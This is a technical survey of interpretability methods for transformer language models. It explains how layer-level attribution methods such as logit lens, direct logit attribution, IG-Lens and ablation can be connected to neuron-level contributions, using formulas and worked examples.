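# Connecting layer-level attribution with neuron-level analysis in neural network interpretability

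## Layers, neurons and the two kinds of analysis

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, and for language models it does so at two scales. Layer-level attribution scores each layer by how much it contributed to a chosen output, such as the next word after a prompt. Neuron-level analysis examines the individual numerical units inside the layers, called neurons, to find which ones matter and what text they respond to. Even a small modern model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Connecting the two methods means finding the neurons that account for a layer's score and measuring how much of the score they cover. This relies on simple arithmetic in the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models.

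### From a prompt to next-token scores

A transformer language model splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector for each one. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus every update so far. Most researchers now call this running sum the residual stream. They think of it as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues did in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), as a shared channel that every part of the model takes its input from and adds its output to. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the stronger proposition that the stream is the only channel between layers and between token positions.

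Each layer has an attention part and an MLP block. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. At a given token position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, uses them to average linearly transformed copies of the stream vectors there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads are how information gets from one token to another, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their basic job as retrieval. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block) comes next and works on each position separately. With $r$ for the stream, $a$ for the summed output of the heads and $m$ for the output of the MLP block, layer $l$ computes

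$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}.$$

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one column for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2), so the product is a list of scores, called logits, with one for each token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

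A token's logit is a sum with one term for each attention head, each MLP block and the starting vector, because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this sum out in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Normalisation complicates it a little because it divides the whole vector by a number that depends on all the entries. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) fix that number at its value in the real run, so that each layer's output affects the logits linearly.

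### What a neuron is

The neurons are inside the MLP block. The block multiplies the incoming stream vector by one matrix to get a longer vector (3,072 entries in GPT-2), applies a nonlinear function to each entry on its own, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection, which brings it back to the width of the stream. A neuron is one entry of the long vector, taken after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Its value on a given token is its activation. Each neuron has its own row in the down-projection matrix, and this row is the neuron's output vector, which stays the same whatever the prompt. The output of the block is the sum over its neurons of activation times output vector:

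$$m = \sum_{u} h_u\, w_u + b.$$

Here $h_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$, $w_u$ is its output vector and $b$ is a bias vector. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes the bias in its version of the formula, but models such as Llama omit it. The identity is exact on every input, and only the activations change between prompts.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) interprets this arithmetic as a memory lookup, in which a neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain inputs and its output vector is the value that a match retrieves. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues extended the sum to the vocabulary. The dot product of a neuron's output vector with a token's unembedding vector gives a fixed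 score for that pair, and the activation scales it. If the score is 0.3 and the activation is 2, the neuron adds 0.6 to the token's logit, which multiplies the token's probability by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8, before the softmax renormalises. The neurons' additions, with the bias, sum exactly to what the MLP block adds to the logit, a property called conservation.

Llama 3 and many other current models use a gated MLP, which has two input matrices instead of one. The block multiplies its input by each matrix, applies the nonlinearity to one of the products, and multiplies the result by the other product, entry by entry. A neuron in such a model is one entry of the combined vector. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) uses the same definition. The identity still holds for gated MLPs because it depends only on the down-projection.

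Ferrando and colleagues use rotations to explain why neurons are read before the down-projection and not from the entries of the block's output. If the block were only two matrices in a row, one could rotate the intermediate vector in any direction and undo the rotation in the second matrix without changing the model's behaviour, so no single entry would have a particular meaning. A nonlinearity that acts on each entry separately removes this freedom and makes single entries more likely to carry separate meanings. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the choice in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B and sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that together produce the behaviour, and found that those built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from entries of the MLP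 output.

Older papers use "neuron" more broadly. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, count any single dimension of any component as a neuron, so the output of one layer of BERT base, an early text-encoding transformer, has 768 neurons. A finding about neurons in this sense may not hold for MLP neurons.

Neurons far outnumber layers. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in each of the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models they studied, which have roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3-4B, has 36 layers with 9,728 neurons each. It has 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, the components that circuit researchers usually take as their units.

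### Three meanings of a layer's contribution

The phrase "the contribution of a layer" can refer to three different quantities. In a hypothetical example, a model completes a sentence about France with "Paris", whose final logit is 9. Applying the unembedding just before layer 10 gives "Paris" a logit of 4, and applying it just after gives 5. Deleting layer 10 and rerunning the model lowers the final logit to 6. The contribution of layer 10 could then mean the 1 it adds directly to the logit, the logit of 5 just after it, or the drop of 3 in the final logit when it is deleted.

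The 1 comes from what the layer writes to the residual stream. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the layer's update by the token's unembedding vector, a method called direct logit attribution. It measures the layer's direct effect, which is the influence that reaches the output through the residual stream without passing through any later layer.

The 5 is the total in the stream at that depth, including everything from earlier layers. The logit lens measures this quantity by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate vector. McGrath and colleagues credit the technique to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020). A later variant, the tuned lens, first passes the vector through a small learned transformation for each layer, which corrects a bias in the logit lens. Both measure a level at each layer. As Nguyen (2026) points out in *IG-Lens*, these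 levels do not add up to a meaningful total, but the differences between successive levels add up to the overall change. A difference can be negative. In one of Nguyen's examples, from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the token "capital" had nearly all of its final probability by layer 12, lost 0.08 of it at layer 14 and regained it at layer 15.

The 3 is the total effect, the change in the output when the layer is removed and all later layers respond to its absence. Later layers may depend on what the missing layer wrote, which would make the total effect larger than the direct effect. They can also compensate for the missing layer and make the total effect smaller, so that the logit of "Paris" might fall only to 8.7. McGrath and colleagues found such self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model, where the direct and total measures disagreed in most layers.

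Only one of these quantities, the MLP block's share of what the layer adds to the residual stream, can be split into a sum over neurons. The total effect can't be split this way because later layers respond nonlinearly when several neurons are removed at once. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* found that the effects of removing 100 neurons one at a time did not add up to the effect of removing them together.

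### Ablation, patching and gradients

To measure a total effect, researchers have to intervene in the computation. Ablation replaces a part's activation with zero, or with its average over some set of inputs, and records how the output changes. Zeroing a neuron deletes its single term from the sum above. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) explains this for sets of neurons. But zero may be far from the neuron's usual value, in which case later layers receive vectors unlike any that occur in normal use. This is the main reason to prefer an average.

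Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with its value from a run on another input. The researcher pairs a clean prompt, such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =", with a corrupted prompt that has the same form but a different answer, then copies the unit's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the output moves towards the other answer, the unit carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Each unit needs a separate run, which is practical for 1,188 components but very slow for 350,208 neurons.

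Gradient-based attribution estimates all the patching results together. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient of the output score $L$ with respect to every activation, that is, how fast the score changes as the activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the corrupted input $x'$ and the clean input $x$ in the neuron's activation gives

$$\text{score}_u = \bigl(h_u(x') - h_u(x)\bigr)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial h_u}.$$

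This is a straight-line approximation. It is inaccurate when the gradient is near zero at the clean activation but a larger change would still affect the output. Integrated gradients reduces the error by averaging the gradient over several points on a path between the two inputs. Li and Subramani use five points.

### How the two lines of work grew apart

Layer-level work on language models began with probing. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors at one layer. Ferrando and colleagues trace probes in language processing to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Comparing probes across layers shows where the information becomes readable, but a good probe doesn't prove that the model uses that information. The lenses that followed in 2020 needed no labelled property because they used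 the model's own unembedding instead of a classifier. Circuit research added causal tests but still studied large units. In 2023, for example, Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 picks the right name in a sentence about two people, using a circuit that consisted only of attention heads.

The search for single neurons is about as old as work on whole representations. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues plotted the activations of individual units over passages of text and looked for patterns by eye. Two years later, Kádár and colleagues collected the 20 five-word contexts that most strongly activated each neuron and named the common theme by hand. Causal methods came later. Lakretz and colleagues ablated neurons in 2019 to find those whose removal flipped a prediction, and in 2021 Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to pick out MLP neurons that express particular facts. According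 to Sajjad and colleagues, researchers study whole representations to find out how much knowledge of a concept a layer contains, and they study neurons to find out how that knowledge is arranged.

Doubts about neurons widened the gap between the two kinds of analysis, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Arora and colleagues report that most circuit researchers believed neurons to be uninterpretable, and either kept working with heads and blocks or switched to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn a new set of units from the model's activations. They found that neuron circuits can be as small as circuits of these learned units, which is a good reason to reconsider neurons, at least for the grammatical tasks on which they compared the two.

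Some writers call layer-level analysis "global" and neuron-level analysis "local", but Sajjad and colleagues use these words in their survey for the range of inputs. In their sense, a global method gathers statistics over many examples, and a local one explains a single example. This distinction is independent of scale. A lens applied to one prompt is layer-level and local, and Kádár's collection of contexts is neuron-level and global. It is safer to use "layer-level" and "neuron-level" for scale, and to state whether a result concerns one prompt or many.

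Each kind of analysis lacks information the other could provide. A layer map might show that a few MLP blocks add most of the support for "Paris" to the residual stream, but not which of the thousands of neurons in each block supplied it, or by what steps. A ranked list of neurons identifies individual neurons, but the ranking does not show whether the top ten account for 90% of the behaviour or 10%. Li and Subramani encountered both problems in the same models. Circuits of heads and blocks were too coarse to isolate what is particular to a task, and circuits of neurons were too fine to characterise the task as a whole.

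Coverage can be measured even for very short lists of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies nine neurons, spread over seven layers, for the plural ending "-s". The test keeps chosen subsets of the nine, together with a set of neurons labelled "always on", and measures how far the model's prediction moves from the original. The result describes the nine as a group without dividing the credit among the seven layers, and it depends on which neurons are in the "always on" set.

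## Measuring how much each layer contributes

Lenses, direct logit attribution, and ablation or patching measure different aspects of a layer's contribution. They can rank the same layers in opposite orders, and only some produce a score that can be divided among a layer's neurons.

### Reading a prediction at each depth

From the stream vector after layer $l$, the logit lens computes

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(N(r^{(l)})\,W_U\bigr).$$

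Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $N$ is the final normalisation, which the lens recomputes for the vector at that depth. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every layer and position. Researchers usually show it as a grid with the most probable token in each cell. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information later layers depend on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

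Early readings are often poor because the unembedding works on the final layer's vectors, and earlier layers may encode the same information along other directions. The learned transformation in the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$ for each layer:

$$p^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(N(A_l\, r^{(l)} + b_l)\,W_U\bigr).$$

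Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* that the logit lens is the special case of the tuned lens in which $A_l$ is the identity matrix and $b_l$ is zero. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the difference between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Unlike the logit lens, the tuned lens therefore measures how well a linear map can predict the model's final output from an intermediate layer's vector. It may succeed before the model itself has turned the information into a prediction. A third variant, the Jacobian lens, replaces the learned matrix with the average derivative of the top layer's vector with respect to the intermediate one. *MicroLens* (2026) describes this average as a one-time estimate from web text.

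The result depends on the choice of lens and on the text used to fit it. Pettyjohn and colleagues computed the depth at which each lens's top token settles on the model's final answer. In GPT-2, the logit lens and the tuned lens gave depths within one layer of each other on 45% of examples, and the rank correlation between their depths was −0.08. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted Jacobian lenses to English text and to Chinese text and applied both to the same vectors in Ministral-3-8B. At one layer the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while lenses refitted on the same language differed on at most 10%. English words in a fitted lens's middle-layer output are therefore weak evidence that the model computes "in English".

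Even a good lens may show "Paris" as the top token after layer 20 when earlier layers did nearly all the work.

### What each layer writes towards the answer

Direct logit attribution isolates one layer's own writing. Let $u^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$ be the update that layer $l$ adds to the stream, and let $d$ be the unembedding vector of the answer minus that of a rival, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Llama and many other models use a normalisation that divides the vector by its root-mean-square size $\sigma$ and multiplies each entry by a learned weight $\gamma$. The layer's score is then

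$$D_l = \frac{u^{(l)} \cdot (\gamma \odot d)}{\sigma(r^{(L)})},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $r^{(L)}$ is the stream after the last layer. All layers share the same divisor, which comes from the real run. The scores, together with the starting vector's term, therefore sum exactly to the final difference in logits between "Paris" and "Rome". GPT-2's normalisation, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a bias. Subtracting the mean is a linear step, and the bias contributes a constant, so the sum still holds.

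Subtracting the rival token's logit removes any amount that a layer adds equally to all logits, which has no effect on the softmax probabilities. A layer that raised every logit by 3 would score 3 if we measured only the "Paris" logit, but zero if we measured the difference.

Fixing the divisor makes the scores add up, but it leaves out each layer's effect on the divisor. Suppose a model normalises a two-entry vector to length 1 and reads the answer's score from the first entry. The final vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the answer scores 0.6. If one layer contributed (0, 4), its direct logit attribution is zero. But without that layer the vector would be (3, 0) and the answer would score 1, so the layer lowered the score by making the vector longer.

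*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the size of this error. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, the experiment compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect, which subtracts the head's output from the final stream and normalises again:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = N(r^{(L)})\,W_U - N(r^{(L)} - c)\,W_U.$$

Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the gap was zero, which follows from the algebra. The comparison covered only heads and used only the correct token's logit, so the error could be larger or smaller for whole layers or for logit differences.

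Direct logit attribution also divides easily into finer parts because each score is a dot product, so one can split either the residual stream or the token's vector. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits the attention part of each layer's score by head and then by the position the head draws on, which shows how much of a token's logit comes directly from the system prompt and how much from the user's message. To compare "bug" with "insect" after a prompt about a programmer filing a report, He and colleagues split the token's vector instead. They divided a logit difference of 20.37 into learned features worth 20.43 and a remainder of −0.06.

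### IG-Lens

Direct logit attribution explains logits, while readers of a model's output usually care about probabilities. Nguyen proposed IG-Lens to divide a probability among layers exactly. Let $f(r)$ be the probability that the logit lens gives the target token when applied to vector $r$. IG-Lens moves in a straight line from the stream before a layer to the stream after it and integrates the gradient of $f$ along the way:

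$$\mathrm{IG}_l = \int_0^1 \nabla f\bigl(r^{(l-1)} + \alpha\, u^{(l)}\bigr)\cdot u^{(l)}\, d\alpha = f(r^{(l)}) - f(r^{(l-1)}).$$

The second equality is the gradient theorem, which states that integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the difference between its values at the two ends. Adding up the layers cancels every intermediate value, leaving the final probability minus the probability at a baseline. Nguyen uses the average vector over the sequence as the baseline. The proof is correct and takes only a few lines. It covers the final normalisation and the softmax without freezing either, because both are part of $f$.

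The equation also shows that the integral adds little, because a layer's score can be computed by subtracting the logit-lens probability before the layer from the logit-lens probability after it. Nguyen's default estimator needs no gradients and gives the same total with 4 steps as with 64. He acknowledges that the cancellation is elementary and claims only the exact division of probability as new.

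His main example is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model, answering the question "What is the capital of Vietnam?" The tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi". The table gives the scores for these two tokens and for "capital", which comes earlier in the answer. The layer-16 scores for "capital" and "H" were calculated by subtraction from the reported totals.

| Predicted token | Column for layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
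|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.59 | 1.000 |

The pieces of the city's name become readable only in the last few layers. The scores add up to the totals with nothing left for layers 1 to 11, so the layer-12 column must contain everything from the baseline up to layer 12. "Capital" could therefore have become readable at any layer up to 12. Nguyen warns that the scores depend on which layers are included, since each included layer absorbs the credit of the omitted layers below it.

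Equal changes in the logit difference can also change the probability by different amounts. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with equal logits, and three layers in turn each add 2 to the difference in favor of the answer. The answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.881, then to 0.982 and 0.998. IG-Lens therefore gives the layers scores of 0.381, 0.101 and 0.016, while direct logit attribution with a fixed divisor would give each of them 2.

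IG-Lens leaves out the effects a layer has through later layers, a limitation Nguyen accepts in order to get an exact sum. He proposed, but did not run, a causal test in which ablating the layer where a token becomes readable should lower the token's probability more than ablating other layers. The evidence so far shows that the arithmetic is right, but not whether the layers with high scores are the ones the prediction depends on.

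### Removing or replacing a layer's output

For total effects, let $s(x)$ be the chosen output, such as a logit difference, on prompt $x$. The researcher replaces the layer's update with some other vector $\tilde u$, reruns every later layer, and records

$$T_l = s(x) - s\bigl(x;\; u^{(l)} \leftarrow \tilde u\bigr).$$

For ablation, $\tilde u$ is zero or an average, and for patching it is the layer's update on another prompt. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, averages a sublayer's output over the test set separately at each position, which removes what the sublayer computed about each input but keeps its typical output. The model recomputes the final normalisation in both ablation and patching, so nothing has to be frozen.

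Patching can also run in the opposite direction, from a clean run into a corrupted one:

$$P_l = s\bigl(x';\; u^{(l)} \leftarrow u^{(l)}(x)\bigr) - s(x').$$

Patching a layer's clean output into a run on the wrong prompt measures how much of the behaviour that output restores. The result can differ from that of removing the layer. If two layers each supply the same information, removing one may have almost no effect, while restoring either one may recover the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes this possibility for sets of attention heads, and adds that a successful restoration doesn't prove the patched heads are sufficient on their own, because the rest of the model is still running. The same caution applies to patching experiments that trace where a model stores facts.

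### Why total effects do not add up

A model with two blocks shows how the direct and total effects differ. The model has no normalisation, and its stream is a single number that starts at 1. Block 1 adds twice its input, which is 2, and brings the stream to 3. Block 2 adds a copy of its input, which is 3, and brings the output to 6.

Each block's direct effect is the amount it writes, 2 for block 1 and 3 for block 2. If block 1 is removed, block 2 receives 1 instead of 3 and writes 1, so the output is 2, a drop of 4. Removing block 2 leaves an output of 3, a drop of 3. Removing both leaves the starting value of 1, a drop of 5.

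| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Sum | Both removed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 2 | 3 | 5 | |
| Drop under zero ablation | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Block 2 has the larger direct effect, but ablating block 1 changes the output more. Of the output of 6, 1 comes from the starting value without passing through either block, 2 passes through block 1 only, 1 passes through block 2 only, and 2 passes through block 1 and then block 2. Ablating either block removes this last part, so the sum of the two ablation effects, 7, counts it twice. Subtracting the surplus of 2 gives the true joint effect of 5.

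When the output is a linear function of the final stream, the relation between the two measures is

$$T_l = D_l + \sum_{k>l}\bigl(D_k - D_k^{(-l)}\bigr),$$

where $D_k^{(-l)}$ is what layer $k$ writes towards the answer after the removal of layer $l$. For block 1 this gives $2 + (3 - 1) = 4$. The sum is positive when later layers build on layer $l$. It is negative when they write more in its absence, as in the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed.

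Direct effects add up because exactly one layer wrote each part of the final stream. A layer's total effect also includes part of what later layers wrote, and the total effects of those later layers include the same part. One way to divide this overlap is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of removing each block over both orders of removal. Removing block 1 has an effect of 4 if it goes first and 2 if it goes second, an average of 3. For block 2, the effects are 3 and 1, an average of 2. These averages add up to 5, but they rank the blocks in the opposite order from the direct effects. Calculating exact Shapley values also requires a run for every subset of layers, and a model with 80 layers has $2^{80}$ subsets.

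*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) checks for such interactions by dividing the actual drop after removing parts by the sum of those parts' direct contributions. In the example, this ratio is 2 for block 1 alone, 1 for block 2 alone, and 1 for both together. A large group can therefore have a ratio of 1 even when its parts interact strongly. In the paper's GPT-2 results, the ratio computed from raw logits was negative. Measuring the answer's lead over its strongest competitor avoids this problem, and the lead reaches zero exactly when the model's prediction changes.

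### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

The gap between direct and total effects depends on how much later layers use what earlier ones wrote. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined this in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. They ran each prompt normally, ran it again with layer $s$ skipped, and measured how far the update of every later layer $l$ had changed:

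$$\frac{\lVert u^{(l)} - \bar u^{(l)} \rVert}{\lVert u^{(l)} \rVert}.$$

The bar marks the run with the skipped layer. In the two-block model, skipping block 1 changes block 2's update from 3 to 1, a relative change of two thirds. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest relative change over all positions and prompts, in case a layer's output was needed only rarely.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed later updates strongly, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even by this generous measure. Both affected the current prediction about as much. The researchers then skipped layers only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The researchers concluded that the second half refines the current prediction through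 largely independent adjustments.

Their other measurements changed at about the same depth. The size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Updates in most of the first half tended to point against the existing stream vector, which suggests they were erasing some of its content, while those in the second half tended to reinforce it. From the middle onwards, the logit lens's KL divergence from the model's final prediction fell, and more of the lens's top five tokens matched the model's own.

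Csordás and colleagues found that later layers did not matter more for harder problems. They should have mattered more if harder problems needed longer chains of computation. The test used 20 examples at each difficulty level of a mathematics benchmark and 20 for each number of steps in a set of multi-step factual questions. The researchers also trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B model, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. This fits their view that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, although a good linear match doesn't prove that two models compute in the same way. Small models that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so the pattern may not hold for all transformers.

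The layer-skipping results suggest that direct effects are a better guide to a layer's contribution in the second half of such a model than in the first, but the paper doesn't test this directly. Forty small changes can add up if they all point towards or away from the answer. The results also come from only ten mathematics problems, so they may not hold for other tasks.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, later used similar skipping experiments, mainly on Qwen3 models. They scored attention heads by whether the heads seemed to combine information or only preserve it, and found the combining heads concentrated in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the heads that scored highest for combining hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing the preserving heads hurt it least. These results support the claim that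 a layer's importance depends on its depth, but they place the most important computation in the middle of the network rather than throughout its first half.

### How far the measures disagree

Pettyjohn and colleagues compared the layers selected using lenses with the layer where an intervention works best. They used questions that require an intermediate fact, such as the birthplace of a film's director. Each question had an implicit version, which omits the intermediate fact, and an explicit version, which includes it. To find the best layer for the intervention, the researchers subtracted one version's hidden vector from the other's at each layer, multiplied the difference by a strength $\tau$, added it to the implicit run, and recorded the model's final probability for the correct answer. For each lens, the selected layer was the one where the lens's reading of the answer differed most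 between the two versions.

The table shows how much of the best possible gain each choice achieved. The low-rank lens is the paper's less compute-intensive version of the tuned lens.

| Model and strength | Best layer | Low-rank lens | Full tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, $\tau = 2$ | 19 | 100% | 77.1% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, $\tau = 4$ | 17 | 60.8% | 58.7% | 34.2% |
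| Llama 3 70B, $\tau = 2$ | 78 | 100% | not trained | 94.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, $\tau = 4$ | 77 | 82.2% | not trained | 66.3% |

The logit lens selected the final layer in both models. The low-rank lens did better than the logit lens in every row, but the full tuned lens did worse in the first row. At normal strength, $\tau = 1$, the final layer was the best place to intervene, and every method captured 80 to 100% of the gain. The trained lens therefore has an advantage only when the added vector is unnaturally strong. At $\tau = 4$ in the 8B model, intervening even at the layer chosen by the low-rank lens changed the model's top token in 83% of examples. The experiment also measures where adding information helps most, which may not be where ablation does the most damage.

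A second experiment in the same work shows more clearly that visibility differs from causal effect. The researchers used lenses to find where toxic language was most readable in Llama 3 8B, then tried to suppress it at six kinds of site in the network. Readability and the success of the intervention had a rank correlation of −0.43, though the exact value means little with only six kinds of site. MLP outputs showed the least detectable toxicity, yet changing them reduced toxic language the most. This result matters for anyone who wants to go on to study neurons, because choosing sites by lens readability would have led them away from the MLP blocks.

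In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) ranked layers in two ways, by how much the model's loss rose when they bypassed each layer and by how much fine-tuning changed its weights. The two rankings were negatively correlated in every transformer they tested up to 14 billion parameters, with early layers mattering most by the bypass measure and late layers changing most in fine-tuning. The correlation was closer to zero in two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

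The fine-tuning and bypass rankings can disagree because the first measures where a model absorbs new training and the second measures which layers it already relies on. This makes it risky to replace ablation with measures that take less compute. Gradient-based scores agreed better with the bypass ranking, while the size of a layer's activations agreed better with the fine-tuning ranking. Ranking layers by activation size could therefore favour those the existing model relies on least. The first layer accounted for much of the damage from bypassing, as expected if all later layers build on it, but excluding it from the comparison didn't reverse the result in the transformers with up to 14 billion parameters.

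### Choosing a score that neurons can share

Neurons can share a direct logit attribution score because it is linear in the MLP block's output, but they cannot share a lens reading or an ablation effect. The attention part comes off first, as it contains no MLP neurons, and the rest of the layer's score is

$$\frac{m^{(l)}\cdot(\gamma\odot d)}{\sigma(r^{(L)})} = \sum_u h_u\,\frac{w_u\cdot(\gamma\odot d)}{\sigma(r^{(L)})} + \text{a bias term}.$$

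An IG-Lens layer score can also be divided among neurons if one keeps the gradient integral, because the average gradient along the path multiplies the layer's update. The default version only subtracts two probabilities, so it gives a single number for the layer that can't be divided. Nguyen doesn't report dividing scores among neurons. Conductance, an older method that integrates gradients through a layer, was designed to produce neuron scores.

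Attribution with a frozen LayerNorm divisor misses the effect of some neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Medium. They have large output weights but affect all logits almost equally, so their direct score on any logit difference is small. Replacing any one neuron's activation with its average still raised the model's loss, but this effect disappeared in the version without LayerNorm. The neurons change the size of the residual stream, and therefore the divisor, which makes the whole prediction more or less confident.

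To include effects through later layers, one can apply the gradient estimate of patching to the whole block:

$$\bigl(m^{(l)}(x') - m^{(l)}(x)\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial m^{(l)}} = \sum_u \bigl(h_u(x') - h_u(x)\bigr)\, w_u\cdot\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial m^{(l)}}.$$

The neuron scores add up exactly to the block's estimate, but that estimate may be far from the true patching effect. In the same LayerNorm study, removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 small had to pick the right name. This suggests that the error comes from other nonlinear steps, such as attention.

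A practical first step, before looking at any neuron, is to compute the block's direct score and its ablation effect on the same logit difference. If the two are close, direct scores are a reasonable first choice for dividing the block's contribution among its neurons, although the two can also be close because opposing influences through later layers cancel. If ablation lowers the logit difference by much more than the direct score, later layers probably use what the block wrote, and ranking neurons by direct score could miss the ones that supply it. The gradient estimate is then the better choice, provided that patching the whole block confirms its total.

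## Dividing a layer's contribution among its neurons

The direct effect of an MLP block splits exactly among its neurons. Each neuron's share is its activation times the projection of its output vector onto the answer direction, which separates the answer's logit from a rival's. A very active neuron therefore contributes nothing if its output vector is orthogonal to that direction.

Shares can be negative, which makes percentages misleading. If a block adds 2 to the logit difference, its neurons' positive shares may total 50 and their negative shares −48, so the ten largest shares may sum to several times the block's score.

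The split also covers only neurons at the last token position, because the model computes the next-token logits from the stream at that position alone. A neuron that detects a plural subject three words earlier has no direct effect on the verb and can influence it only through an attention head that carries the information forward. *ADAG* (2026) computed every MLP neuron's contribution to the next-token logit in 100 web documents. More than half the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most was at an earlier position than the one where the prediction was made, so methods that divide only direct effects would miss it.

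### Total effects in a small network

In the linear two-block example, block 1 raises the stream from 1 to 3 and block 2 doubles it to 6. Suppose block 1 consists of two neurons, one writing +3 and the other −1. Without the +3 neuron, the stream after block 1 is 0 and so is the output, a drop of 6. Without the −1 neuron, the stream is 4 and the output rises to 8, which counts as a drop of −2. The two total effects sum to 4, the effect of removing the whole block, because block 2 is linear and doubles whatever each neuron wrote.

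Now suppose that block 2 adds only the amount by which the stream exceeds 2. The normal output is 3 + 1 = 4. Removing the +3 neuron lowers it to 0, a drop of 4, and removing the −1 neuron raises it to 6, which counts as a drop of −2. These drops sum to 2, but removing both neurons leaves an output of 1, a drop of 3. Any method that divides the 3 between the two neurons needs a rule for sharing the part that depends on both.

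### Conductance

One way to share it comes from integrated gradients, which researchers first used to divide a network's output among its inputs. Let $F$ be the output, $x$ the input, and $x'$ a baseline input such as a black image or a set of zero vectors. The method moves from $x'$ to $x$ in a straight line, $x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$, and gives input $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

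By the gradient theorem, these scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden neurons. If every path from input to output passes through a layer with neurons $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the chain rule gives

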